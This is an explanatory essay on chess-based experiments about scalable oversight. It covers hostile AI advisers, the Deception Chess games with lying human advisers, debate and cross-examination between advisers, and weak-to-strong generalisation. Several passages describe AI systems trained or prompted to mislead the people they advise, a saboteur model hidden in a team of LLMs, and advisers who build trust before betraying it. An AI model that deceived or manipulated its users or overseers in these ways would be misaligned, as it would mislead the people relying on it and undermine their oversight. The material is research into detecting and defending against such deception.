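An adviser can also try too hard to look honest, as Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed. In one of his examples, an investor consults a financial adviser who may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. Suppose the stock is equally likely to do well or badly, the adviser's information is right 90% of the time, and the adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. A dishonest adviser always recommends buying. If they will never meet again, an honest one has no reason to lie, so a warning against the stock must be honest and lowers the chance that it will do well from 50% to 10%. A recommendation to buy raises the chance only to 63%:

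0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 0.63

The adviser recommends the stock with probability 0.95 if it will do well (0.5 × 0.9 from an honest adviser plus 0.5 from a dishonest one) and with probability 0.55 if it will do badly.

An honest adviser who hopes to advise the investor again has a reason to warn against a good stock, because recommending it would look suspicious. Morris proves that if honest advisers care enough about their reputation, the investor learns nothing from the advice. In the same way, a friendly chess adviser that avoided every suspicious-looking move might recommend only moves the player would have found alone. The parallel is imperfect because Morris's dishonest adviser always pushes for the same decision, whereas a hostile chess adviser can recommend any type of move.

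### Why a hostile adviser needs to understand human error

A hostile adviser that suggested obvious blunders would soon lose its influence, so it has to find moves that look good to the player but turn out badly a few moves later. Skill at chess is not enough for this, because whether a move looks good depends on how people see the board. Miller and colleagues point out that the engine now known as Maia had already predicted, with some success, when people would make serious mistakes.

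The adviser also has difficulty timing a bad recommendation. If the opponent fails to punish the mistake, the player may notice it in time and stop listening. The opponent is no stronger than the player, so a flaw too deep for the player to see may also be too deep for the opponent. The adviser could recommend good moves for a while to build trust, but the player might then reach a position that is easy to win without help.

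Hamade and colleagues' engine also exploited weak opponents. Its moves made the opposing Maia lose about 1.4 more points of winning probability on the next move. The researchers then replaced the standard Maia with 23 versions that imitated individual human players. The engine still relied on a general model of players at the nearest rating, and its median score fell to 53.3%, but it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. But engines designed for Maia lost when the weak player was a shallow version of Stockfish, which makes different kinds of mistakes. A hostile adviser could therefore probably manage with a general model of human players, though a model of the individual would work better.

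These were all programs, but *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied human teams. It found that a hostile AI assistant could harm them in a trivia game by learning to predict how their trust would change.

### What the experiment would measure

The main result would be the probability of friendliness below which the player ignores all advice. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40% worse news than one of 20%. They would also want to know whether the player does best by following only advice it can understand. If so, comprehensibility might be the key to using more powerful oracles. In a shorter version published in 2021, they add that the oracle approach is less likely to be useful if players cannot make reasonable use of the advice.

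The cut-off would be hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how much good advice helps and bad advice hurts. The same player could have a cut-off of 40% in one set of positions and 20% in another. The training might also produce a player that ignores useful advice. Morris points out that when sending messages carries no penalty, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores them and the adviser therefore has no reason to make them informative. A player program could get stuck in this equilibrium, at least if it receives only bare suggestions that it cannot check. Researchers should repeat the training from different starting points before concluding that the advice was useless.

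Miller and colleagues also warn that developers who had learned to outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly believe they could safely handle a general one. Chess would not prepare them for a system that could manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests. Hostile advisers could cause problems in other tasks too. For example, an adviser that learned to hide fatal flaws in simulated bridges might produce a design that an engineer later used by mistake.

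### Has anyone built it?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working version of the four-player system. People have played similar games with human advisers, and researchers have tried a variation suggested by Miller and colleagues, in which two advisers debate in front of the player. In a related chess experiment, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that warning a team of language models about a possible saboteur made the team play worse when it had no saboteur.

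The nearest equivalent outside chess is an experiment in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026). It gave six recent language models practical tasks, such as choosing the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam. GPT-5 advised them, with access to the right answers and secret instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Helpful advice raised this by about 20 percentage points, and misleading advice lowered it by about 41. The figures are rough because there were only 24 tasks.

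The models could often recognise bad advice when the researchers asked them to rate it. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the recommended action an average of 0.54 when the adviser was helpful and −0.47 when it was misleading. Robinson and colleagues used these ratings in a safeguard that resembles the rule about committing to a move first. The model chooses an action without seeing the advice and separately rates the action the adviser recommends. A formula then updates an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5. If the two actions differ, the program follows the adviser only when this estimate exceeds the model's expected success rate on its own.

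After one suggestion with a positive rating v, the formula reduces to 0.5 + 0.25v², so a model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would accept the suggestion only if it rated it at about 0.9 or higher. This safeguard raised success under misleading advice by 36 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17. A written warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under misleading advice by only 18 points and still lowered it under helpful advice by 16.

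It would probably work less well against a chess oracle. The adviser in this experiment was prompted to mislead the models but not trained against them, and they could usually judge its suggestions. A player with a much stronger adviser might rate a losing move highly because it cannot see the refutation, and the formula would then assign more trust to the adviser that misled it.

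## Two games with honest and dishonest human advisers

Three years after Miller and colleagues proposed training hostile chess advisers, volunteers on the forum LessWrong tried a simpler version with human advisers. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who wanted to know whether people could use AI systems to do safety research without being able to trust the answers. In a Facebook post, he suggested giving chess players three expert advisers, two of whom are lying, and seeing whether the players improve. A LessWrong user called Zane asked for volunteers on 25 October 2023 and then organised two games.

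### The rules

Player A, the weakest player, chooses the moves for one side. Player B, the opponent, should normally beat A but lose to the advisers. The three advisers, called C, discuss each position with A. One wants A to win and the other two want A to lose. Someone outside the game assigns the roles at random and privately tells each adviser their own, so the dishonest advisers don't know which of the others is honest.

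If A would normally lose to B, a win is some evidence that the advice helped. One reader suggested also trying an opponent weaker than A, because a loss would then be stronger evidence that the liars had done harm.

The 2020 proposal had a single adviser who might be friendly or hostile, whereas here A is supposed to know that exactly two of the three advisers are lying. If all three recommend the same move, the honest adviser is recommending it too. If they split two to one, the pair includes at least one liar and may include both, so following the majority is a poor rule. A reply to LordWilmgaddark's *Deception chess*, a recruiting post on Chess.com, proposed assuming that any move recommended by two advisers is wrong. LordWilmgaddark answered that this fails too, because liars can give good advice until a crucial move.

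Zane barred the advisers from using engines. The player was supposed to judge the advisers' own reasoning, whether sincere or made up, and an adviser who repeats an engine's move may not understand why it is good. Some readers thought engines would make the liars more dangerous. Another thought that giving engines to everyone would favour the honest adviser, because an ordinary engine looks for good moves, while a liar has to invent details that fit together. Without engines, though, advisers make honest mistakes, which the player cannot easily distinguish from lies.

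### Game 1: the player wins and trusts a liar

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was also the honest adviser. The player, Alex, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation (USCF) scale, and the advisers at up to 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com program officially rated 1600. Zane thought that rating was inflated and put it at 1200 to 1300 USCF. If these guesses are right, Alex would average 0.05 to 0.15 points per game against it without help. The participants talked in an online chat and used about two and a half of the three hours available.

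Alex had White. The liars, who went by Aphyer and Adam, suggested good moves at first to avoid giving themselves away. White's first big mistake was 17.d6, which Adam suggested and nobody opposed strongly. Zane had considered two replies but missed 17...b6, which attacked White's bishop.

Four moves later, Alex had to choose between 21.Qd3 and 21.Qd5. Zane and Adam supported 21.Qd5. Aphyer thought 21.Qd5 was clearly the best move, but he wanted Alex to play something weaker. He made up a danger that Black might trap the queen there, and said Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed Aphyer and played 21.Qd3.

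The advisers checked the game with an engine and found that the danger was real. After 21.Qd5, Black can check with the bishop on e3 and then move it to d4, where it cuts off the queen's retreat down the d-file. White's own pawns on c4 and e4 block two of the queen's other ways out. Aphyer had saved Alex from what he later called a potentially game-losing blunder, and this gained him Alex's trust.

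All three advisers seem to have believed that 21.Qd5 was good. If Aphyer had said what he believed, Alex would have heard unanimous advice to play a bad move, and Alex treated unanimous advice as a strong signal. Knowing which adviser was honest would not have helped him, since the honest adviser was wrong. An engine check of Aphyer's claim, as in the commentary test, would have marked it as true and revealed nothing about his intentions.

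On move 30 Zane, the honest adviser, suggested pushing White's pawn from f6 to f7, where Black could take it. The pawn would attack the king and queen together, and Zane expected the exchanges to leave an ending that White would win. In one line, 30.f7+ Rxf7 31.Qxf7+ Qxf7 32.Rxf7 Kxf7, each side keeps a bishop and White has six pawns to Black's five. But the sacrifice looked like sabotage. Everyone was suspicious of it, and Alex played 30.Qc6 instead. This did no harm, because Black replied carelessly and White pushed the pawn on the next move, winning the queen for the pawn and a rook.

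Zane later wondered whether it would have been better to hold back moves that looked suspicious, which Miller and colleagues thought a friendly adviser might need to do. A reader proposed that the adviser instead name the move they consider best, admit that it looks suspicious, and also recommend a safer one. This keeps the adviser honest, but a liar could use the same words to steer the player towards a weaker move.

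Alex won easily after that. When the advisers asked whom he had trusted, he said there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest one. Adam, who did not know the others' roles, was 90% sure it was Zane.

Aphyer planned to tell the truth almost all the time, build trust and betray Alex late in the game. He did gain Alex's trust. At one point Zane and Adam recommended one move, Aphyer mentioned that he might play another, and Alex played Aphyer's move without further discussion. But the opponent's position collapsed before Aphyer could use this trust. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough.

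Adam was more aggressive and lost Alex's trust. He kept recommending moving the king to h1, which everyone else considered bad. He later explained that he felt unable to withdraw the suggestion without a concrete refutation, because an honest adviser would not give way to two people who were probably lying. A reader disagreed, saying that an honest adviser could still defend the move and also offer an acceptable alternative.

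### Game 2: the player distrusts a liar and follows the advice

In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess. He played Black against Komodo 10, officially rated 1400. His advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was the honest adviser, and Blake and Henri were the liars.

Komodo played badly, and by move 22 Black was three pawns ahead. Black's knight had just captured a pawn on c2 and was attacking a rook on a1, but White's queen on f2 was attacking Black's queen on g2. Blake suggested 22...Nxa1, taking the rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. The group believed it was running out of time, and Max took the rook immediately. White replied 23.Qxg2, winning the queen, and delivered checkmate on move 34.

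The mistake was simple. Black could have played 22...Qxf2 first, and after 23.Rxf2 the knight could still have taken the rook. To refute Blake's suggestion, Max had to look one move ahead and notice that his queen was under attack. A beginner may well miss this, but a judge at this level can check the claim without being a strong player, given time and a habit of looking for captures.

After the game, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He may have become sure only after losing his queen, so he did not necessarily know he was following a liar. Either way, identifying a liar by the end of a game is not enough to prevent damage from the liar's advice.

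Max also hadn't realised that there were two liars. Once Zane told him, he named Henri as the other with 90% confidence. If only one adviser were lying, any two who agreed would include an honest one, so his misunderstanding would have made majority advice look much safer than it was. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, Blake and Henri preferred a knight move, and Max followed the majority.

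### Good results and good guesses

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 USCF | Max, a beginner |
| Advisers | Up to about 1500–1600 USCF | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 USCF | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% that a liar was the honest one | Sure about one liar, 90% about the other |

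Alex won while trusting the wrong person, and Max lost although he ended up judging all three advisers correctly. Alex would have seemed the better judge of advice if the study had recorded only wins, but Max would have if it had only asked players to name the liars.

Alex deliberately concentrated on the moves rather than on testing which advisers were honest, though he noted who had recommended a move that turned out badly. He believed that every move he made had the support of at least one adviser, and many were good moves he would not have considered himself. He found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move improved his position than to find a good move. People who hope to supervise AI research rely on the same assumption, that checking work is easier than producing it.

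His account is useful but hard to verify, because he did not follow Miller and colleagues' proposal to commit to a move before hearing the advice. Doing so would have produced around 30 measurements of whether he used advice well, instead of one win. It would also have shown how much his win depended on the opponent's mistakes.

Both players also passed up exchanges that would have simplified the position. In Game 1 Zane strongly recommended exchanging bishops on move 16, but Alex followed Aphyer's objection. In Game 2 Max declined an exchange of queens. Exchanges tend to help a weak player who is ahead, because there are fewer ways to go wrong with fewer pieces on the board. They also give a dishonest adviser fewer chances to mislead, so a player who distrusts all the advisers has a reason to prefer them.

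### Do confusion and time pressure spoil the test?

Zane found it worrying that the liars did better as the gap in skill widened. Max could not follow lines of more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue in terms of general strategy. Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions in those terms than the liars did. But Zane also noted that Max's confusion about notation and the rules, and the short time limit, could have caused the result.

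The confusion affected the game. On move 15 the advisers suggested moving a pawn to h6, but Max moved a different pawn to g6. His second move may also have resulted from a misunderstanding. Max often decided quickly because he was afraid of running out of time, although the game finished with more than half an hour to spare.

One reader objected that these were not confounders. People who ask an AI for help with a problem they barely understand will also be confused and short of time, and preventing basic errors is part of an adviser's job. An honest adviser could have stopped the game to teach Max the notation. If the adviser didn't propose this for fear of looking dishonest, that would also be a finding. Conor and Zane did explain some notation during the opening, but evidently not enough.

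A second reader replied that the player needs some basic competence. A beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers, and nobody would put someone who had never programmed in charge of a hard programming task. The first reader answered that today's researchers may understand the safety of superhuman AI about as well as that person understands programming.

Zane accepted that "confounder" was the wrong word for the time limit, which was part of the design, but still thought longer games would be more realistic. Zane did not change position on notation, and argued that people who supervise AI research may not know how to reach their goal but should at least know what it is, whereas Max was unsure how the game worked.

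Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. A test of whether a confused person with mixed advisers gets good results should include the confusion. Measuring how much harm the liars do requires a comparison in which the same kind of player, equally confused and hurried, has three honest advisers. One volunteer had suggested such a control before the games began. It would also measure how much having several advisers hurts the player, since they may cause confusion by recommending moves from different plans. Without the control, nobody can tell how much of Max's defeat to blame on Blake and Henri, although 22...Nxa1 is the strongest evidence against them, since Conor's warning was clear and notation played no part.

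### What two games can show

Two games are enough to show that a player can win while trusting a dishonest adviser, that an argument meant to mislead can lead to the right move, and that a clear warning from an honest expert can fail to stop a blunder.

The two games cannot show how often such things happen, or whether a larger skill gap makes deception easier. Game 2 had a larger gap than Game 1, but it also had a different player, advisers and opponent. The ratings were partly guesses and came from separate rating pools, and Max had no rating. Zane had wanted a larger gap in Game 1, but he had to use people who were available at the same time, and he could not find an opponent that would reliably beat Alex and lose to the advisers. Neither player had a set of games without advice for comparison.

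Large samples also take a lot of people's time in this format. If a researcher expects lying advisers to cut a player's win rate from 50% to 30%, they would need about 93 games with liars and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Each game occupies a player and three advisers for two and a half hours, so the study would take about 1,860 person-hours.

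The dishonest advisers also weren't much like a dangerous AI system. Aphyer misjudged both the opponent and the key position, and thought he had played his part too badly for the game to be much of a guide to superhuman AI. Zane found Alex's win somewhat encouraging but noted that an AI system might have many more chances to deceive people and might need to succeed only once.

### Later versions

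Between the two games, Zane planned a design that would need fewer resources. *Suggestions for chess puzzles* (2023) describes showing players separate positions with anonymous advice, so that they could not learn from earlier moves whom to trust. Each position should have one clearly best move that experts with a rating of about 2000 USCF would almost always find but a weak player would not. Zane preferred positions without a short tactical solution, because players can often check tactics for themselves. Such positions may be rare, since quiet positions often have several moves of similar value.

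Zane never got beyond the two full games. In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis, whose comment had prompted the puzzle plan, published written debates about single positions. On 1 January 2024 Chris Land, a chess master, proposed another version, in which players would rate advice about particular moves and then see the correct answer. Some rounds might have no liars, which would be a useful control because Land expected almost any human advice to look deceptive against a strong opponent. Land also pointed out that weak players usually miss the best move rather than reject it. A liar can therefore recommend a poor move over even worse ones and never mention the best.

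Zane later suggested automating the game, with language models in all five roles and chess engines of different strengths to help them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this version. The closest experiment is by Le Mercier and colleagues, in which four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed and voted on each chess move. In 20 games with one saboteur in the team and no warning, the median final position was 284.5 centipawns in the opponent's favour. In another 20 games, the researchers warned the team that a saboteur might be present, and the median was 145 centipawns in the team's favour. When the same model read full discussions and tried to identify the saboteurs, it missed 61% of them. As in Alex's game, caution about moves seems to have worked better than trying to identify the liar. But the team members were equally strong, so the experiment did not test whether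 a weak player can use advice from stronger ones.

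## Written debates over a single chess position

Confirming that a chess move wins means checking every possible reply to it. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves at each of the next three turns, a player who prepares one answer to each reply must still cover about 27,000 lines (30 × 30 × 30). No judge will read them all, but an adviser who knows a refutation can show the judge that one line.

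In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debates of this kind, rewarding whichever one convinces a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example from the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but a second copy of AlphaZero can propose a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described debate similarly on the podcast AXRP (2021), with one debater holding a whole tree of arguments in mind and the other looking for a leaf with a flaw in it.

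In chess, the claim that White wins has this form:

White has a move x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, White has a move x₂ such that, for every reply y₂, … White wins.

The debater supporting the claim chooses the x's, the debater opposing it chooses the y's, and the judge decides only whether White is winning at the end. If both debaters choose as well as possible, the verdict on this single line is also correct for the whole tree. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. They present this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and people are not algorithms.

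The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Accuracy was 74.4% when the program arguing for a wrong digit did not have to commit to one at the start. Chess debaters make a similar commitment when they name a move, although they can still be vague about their reasons.

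### What the argument assumes

Debate works only if the honest side can find the refutation. If one of the 27,000 lines refutes the claim and the honest adviser does not know where to look, checking 100 lines at random would find it less than 0.4% of the time. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Chess is a fairly easy case, because an engine usually finds a refutation in seconds. The advisers also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute.

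The judge must also be able to assess the position at the end of the line. That is easy after checkmate, but a written debate usually stops while many pieces are still on the board. Irving and colleagues would end a debate when the losing side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

The advisers could avoid the problem by playing the game out, as in the Go example. One LessWrong reader suggested this for the Deception Chess games, but Zane, the organiser, refused because nobody can try out a real plan and then take it back. The reader replied that the ban would be hard to enforce. If one adviser says "that move loses a knight" and another answers "but then the queen wins", they are already playing out the game in words.

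### Nineteen half-moves that nobody could follow

In November 2023, Richard Willis tried written debates on people. For *AI debate*, he prepared two positions and wrote what an honest and a dishonest adviser said about each. He aimed the exercise at players rated below 1900 on Lichess, 1700 on Chess.com or 1500 with FIDE, and asked them to choose a move without using an engine.

The text of the first debate was fixed in advance. The dishonest adviser recommended that Black exchange queens at once with ...Qxb5. The honest adviser preferred ...Qc5, intending to drive White's queen away with a pawn and then put a bishop on b3. The dishonest adviser objected that White could win a pawn on b7 and gave a line to prove it. The honest adviser said the line stopped too early and extended it to nineteen half-moves, at the end of which Black wins the pawn back and then another.

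The two sides had narrowed their dispute to one line, which in theory is how a debate should go. Five readers gave a verdict.

| Reader's rating | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 USCF | ...Qxb5 | Natural move, and the case against it seemed weak |
| 1900 Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | White gets doubled pawns and Black is solid |
| About 1450 Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | Could not verify the honest adviser's line |
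| About 1400 Chess.com | Leaned towards ...Qc5 | The other adviser ignored one of White's replies |
| Not stated | ...Qc5, 60% sure | ...Qxb5 looked like the more human move |

The better move was ...Qc5. The two strongest readers both got it wrong, though they were above the level Willis had in mind. The one rated 1900 could not picture the long line and doubted that it mattered, because the position did not seem to depend on any single sequence of moves.

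The reader rated about 1450 spent more than twenty minutes on the position and at first sided with the honest adviser. He then noticed that this adviser had not mentioned a bishop move to c4 he thought was strong. He also wondered why White could not take an undefended knight on a6. Unable to check the rest, he decided that the analysis looked deceptive and switched sides. An engine later showed that he was right about the bishop move but wrong about the knight, since taking it would have allowed mate in two. The honest adviser lost his trust partly through a mistake, because it had defended the right move with a line that was not the best.

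He also thought the order had affected him, because by the time he became suspicious of the honest adviser, he was too tired to examine the dishonest one as closely. An experimenter could measure this effect by reversing the order for half of the readers. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement, since a debate has stopped too soon if the last statement still changes many minds.

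The reader rated about 1400 was suspicious because the dishonest adviser assumed that White would recapture on b5 with a pawn and never mentioned the knight. Looking for missing replies is a good habit, but it worked here by luck, because the honest adviser hadn't mentioned the knight either. Willis had left such moves out to keep the text short.

### A clue from outside the debate

The fifth reader reached the right answer mainly by reasoning about how Willis had come up with the position. The move ...Qxb5 looked natural and ...Qc5 did not, so the reader guessed that Willis had first thought of ...Qxb5 and then learned from an engine that ...Qc5 was better. The position actually came from a book of strategic exercises. The reader also offered a chess argument, but Willis pointed out a mistake in it.

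The reader recognised that this would partly invalidate the test. People choose puzzles for their surprising answers, so a judge could treat a move's strangeness as a clue that it was right, without reading the debate. Someone supervising a real AI system would have no such clue, because nobody would have picked the problem for its surprising answer, and a strange recommendation might be brilliant, mistaken or malicious.

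The commentary test has the same weakness. It uses positions in which players of the judge's strength tend to go wrong, so the natural move is usually bad, and a judge could score well just by avoiding it. Adding positions where the natural move is best would fix this, if there were enough of them that judges couldn't use how natural a move looks to predict whether it is good.

### Cross-examining the advisers

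In the second debate readers could question both advisers, and Willis answered for each. White had a pawn on g4 that Black could capture. The honest adviser recommended h3, which protects it. The dishonest adviser recommended h4, preparing to push the g-pawn, and claimed that Black could not afford to take it because of this line:

1.h4 fxg4 2.Bh7+ Kh8 3.Ng6+ Kxh7 4.Nxf8+ Kg8 5.Nxe6

Once Black's queen recaptures on e6, White has a rook for a knight and a pawn, which normally favours White.

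The reader rated about 1450 questioned both sides at length. He asked the honest adviser where the rooks belonged and what it thought of a position he had reached by experimenting. He asked the dishonest one what would happen after h4 if Black's knight went to e4 or Black's queen took the h-pawn, and how Black would equalise after h3. He then bluffed, telling both that he trusted neither and would choose between two other moves, g5 and Kh1. In the end he played h4, 75% sure that he had found the honest adviser.

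The engine scored h3 at about +2 and h4 at about −2. By the Lichess formula, White's winning chances are about 68% after h3 and 32% after h4. Both moves in his bluff scored about zero, so either would have been better than h4.

He had never asked the honest adviser what happens if Black takes the pawn after h4, although the whole case for h4 depended on the answer. All the traps he set concerned the knight move to e4. He accepted the dishonest adviser's line because he could see that White came out ahead in material. Afterwards he said he had been "way overconfident" and should have asked at least two more questions.

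The honest adviser had nearly given the reader this information in its reply to the bluff, which included the same sequence of checks and captures, starting from 1.Kh1 instead of 1.h4. It explained that White wins material but Black is slightly better, because the position is blocked, the knight is strong and White's rooks have little to do. The reader did not connect this explanation with 1.h4.

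Asking the right question might not have helped the judge either. The debate would have reached the critical line but ended in a position he could not assess. Even with the engine's analysis, he could not see why Black was winning after twelve half-moves, and he thought he would never have found it in a real game. Willis expected the question to reveal that the advisers disagreed, but not necessarily to determine whom the reader would believe.

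The dishonest adviser's answers contained a contradiction that would have been easier to catch. If Black's knight went to e4 after h4, the adviser recommended exchanging it, leaving White with a good knight against a bad bishop. If the knight went to e4 after h3, the adviser argued that Black could hold the position and did not mention the exchange. Willis later confirmed that the exchange wins for White in that case too. Without calculating anything, a reader could have asked why the adviser recommended the exchange in one line and left it out of the other.

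In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues designed a form of cross-examination to bring out such contradictions. In their version a debater, rather than the judge, questions several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other, and can quote their answers to the judge. A liar then has to either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest side a fixed account to attack, or risk contradicting itself. They introduced the method because dishonest debaters kept reinterpreting their own earlier statements, and they report that it seemed to help.

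Willis's advisers could not point out flaws in each other's arguments, because they only answered readers' questions and did not respond to each other. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to find the flaw, but here the reader had to find it. The format was closer to two separate consultancies, so Willis's failure is weak evidence against debate. It is better evidence that a judge who chooses the questions may not ask the most important one.

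The liar also had plenty of time to stop and analyse the position, which makes inventing consistent details much easier in a comment thread than in conversation, where it is hard. When people at OpenAI played a similar game about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, honest players tended to win. To give the liar a fair chance, the group usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information.

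### Faults in the design

Willis acknowledged that the two moves in the first position were too close in strength. Black is better after either, though he expected White to hold a draw after ...Qxb5. A reader who chose ...Qxb5 had picked the second-best move but had not blundered. Barnes and colleagues, who require a question to have one clearly right answer for anyone who understands it, had similar trouble. While writing the dishonest side of some physics problems, they found a reasonable case for that side.

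For such a position, the most honest advice may be that it is hard to say which move is better. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue this and win if the opponent cannot show a clear difference. Willis's format did not allow that answer, so the honest adviser had to defend a small advantage with a very long line of moves.

Willis playing every part caused a different problem. The bluff was meant to make each adviser reveal something while unsure what the other would answer. But Willis suspected a bluff, so both advisers responded as if they did too, and their replies contained the same sample line in almost the same words. The reader thought that a real adviser might take the threat more seriously if he announced a one-in-three chance of ignoring the advice and let a random number decide. Willis's knowledge of the answer may also have affected how persuasively he wrote each side.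 Two authors of similar strength, each arguing for both good and bad moves across many positions, would help separate the effect of honesty from that of writing style.

The second position was also missing a piece at first. A reader complained that the advisers discussed a White knight that was not on the board, and Willis added it on e5. A program that replayed the quoted lines would have caught the error, since 3.Ng6+ is impossible without that knight.

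The readers were self-selected. Willis asked them to answer before looking at other people's responses, but the responses were public, and nobody recorded how many people read the debates and gave up. Only two readers gave a view on the second position, and the one rated about 1400 leaned towards the honest adviser there too. Most readers did not name a move before reading the advice, so there is no way to tell whether the debates improved their choices. The reader rated about 1450 named a knight move to c5, which was probably worse than both the honest adviser's move and the dishonest adviser's.

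Language models could judge far more positions than volunteers can, but they may be poor substitutes. On other tasks, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference its title describes.

### Telling two engines apart without any deception

Some of these readers might have chosen badly even if both advisers had been honest. The LessWrong user Muireall therefore proposed first measuring how well a player can tell a better adviser from a worse one when neither is lying.

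The player would first play a series of games with advice from an engine of about their own strength, and then with stronger engines, to get a rating for each combination. Next, the player would receive advice from two engines without knowing which was which. In one version, they would see only each engine's preferred moves and scores. In another, they would also see each engine's lines up to a certain depth. In a third, they could use the engines however they liked, even playing them against each other. A player who can tell the engines apart should perform almost as well as with the better engine alone.

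Muireall wanted to know whether engines rated 1800 and 2100 are easier to tell apart than engines rated 2700 and 3300, and whether the player is always guessing above some level. Players might also side with the weaker engine because it agrees with them more often. Something like this may have happened in Willis's first debate, where three of the five readers preferred the move that looked natural.

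A rough calculation suggests that single moves may reveal very little. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a gap of 300 points is enough to distinguish two players reasonably well, so there are about ten distinguishable levels of skill. Suppose that a game consists of 30 equal and independent contests, one for each move. If the better player has an average advantage of d in each contest and luck typically shifts the result by s, then over 30 contests the advantage adds up to 30d. Luck adds up only to about s√30, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The advantage is therefore √30, or about 5.5, times clearer in a whole game than in one contest. Ten levels in a game shrink to

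10 / √30 ≈ 1.8

levels in a single move. A gap of 300 points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.85 in a game, would look like a gap of about 55 points, or an expected score of 0.58. Under these assumptions, a judge who saw one recommendation from each engine could hardly do better than guess, even with perfect knowledge of which recommendation was better.

But the moves of a real game are not equally important. Muireall's impression was that a game's worst move explains the result better than the average quality of its moves does. If so, two engines will look the same in most positions, and in a few critical ones the difference will be nearly as clear as in a whole game. The player's rating with two unidentified engines would help to test this. A player who is only guessing should be rated about halfway between the ratings for the two engines if all moves matter equally,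 but close to the rating for the worse engine if a single blunder decides the game.

Muireall did not plan to run the experiment, doubting that any result would change minds about more important questions. Some results would also be hard to interpret, because strong players draw more often and weak engines make mistakes that people would not. Still, the calculation is a reason for anyone designing a chess debate to choose positions like Willis's second, where the two recommendations lead to very different results, over positions like his first.

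## Training a strong model on a weaker model's chess answers

Researchers can study how well a strong model learns from flawed verdicts, rather than trying to improve the verdicts through debate or cross-examination. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using three kinds of task, including chess puzzles. They trained a small model on puzzles with correct solutions, had it answer new puzzles, and trained a larger model on those imperfect answers. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the larger model (the student) does better than the small model that taught it (the supervisor). All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old.

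### A small model in place of a person

In 2023, nobody could observe people supervising a general-purpose model much more capable than themselves. Earlier work was either theoretical or studied people supervising weaker models. Burns and colleagues replaced the person with a small model, so the supervisor was still worse at the task than the model it supervised. Such experiments are quick, need no human participants and work with any pair of models.

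The training rewards the student for copying the supervisor, including its mistakes, which is a reason to expect failure. But a large model may already have the relevant ability from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. In that case, the supervisor only has to show it which task to perform. Similarly, a strong chess player who saw a beginner's puzzle answers might work out that the task was to find the best move, and then do it better than the beginner.

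For the chess task, the supervisor learned from 50,000 Lichess puzzles with solutions. The student then trained on the supervisor's most likely move in each of another 50,000 puzzles, and 5,000 more puzzles served as the test. Each puzzle listed the moves leading up to a position, and the model had to name the first move of the solution. One easy puzzle ends with White's move 22.Rc1, and the answer is 22...Qxc1+, which gives up the queen for a rook and forces mate on the next move.

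### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. In a hypothetical case, the supervisor solves 40% of the test puzzles, the student 55% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 40 points, so the PGR is 37.5%. The PGR would be zero if the student copied its supervisor perfectly and 100% if it matched the ceiling.

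One student can have a lower PGR than another even if both solve the same share of puzzles. If a larger student also solved 55% but its ceiling was 95%, its PGR would be 15/55, or 27%. The formula also does not account for what the student could do before the training. If the first student had solved 60% of the puzzles before any puzzle training, training on the weak model's answers would have made it worse, and its PGR would still be 37.5%.

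### Chess compared with the other tasks

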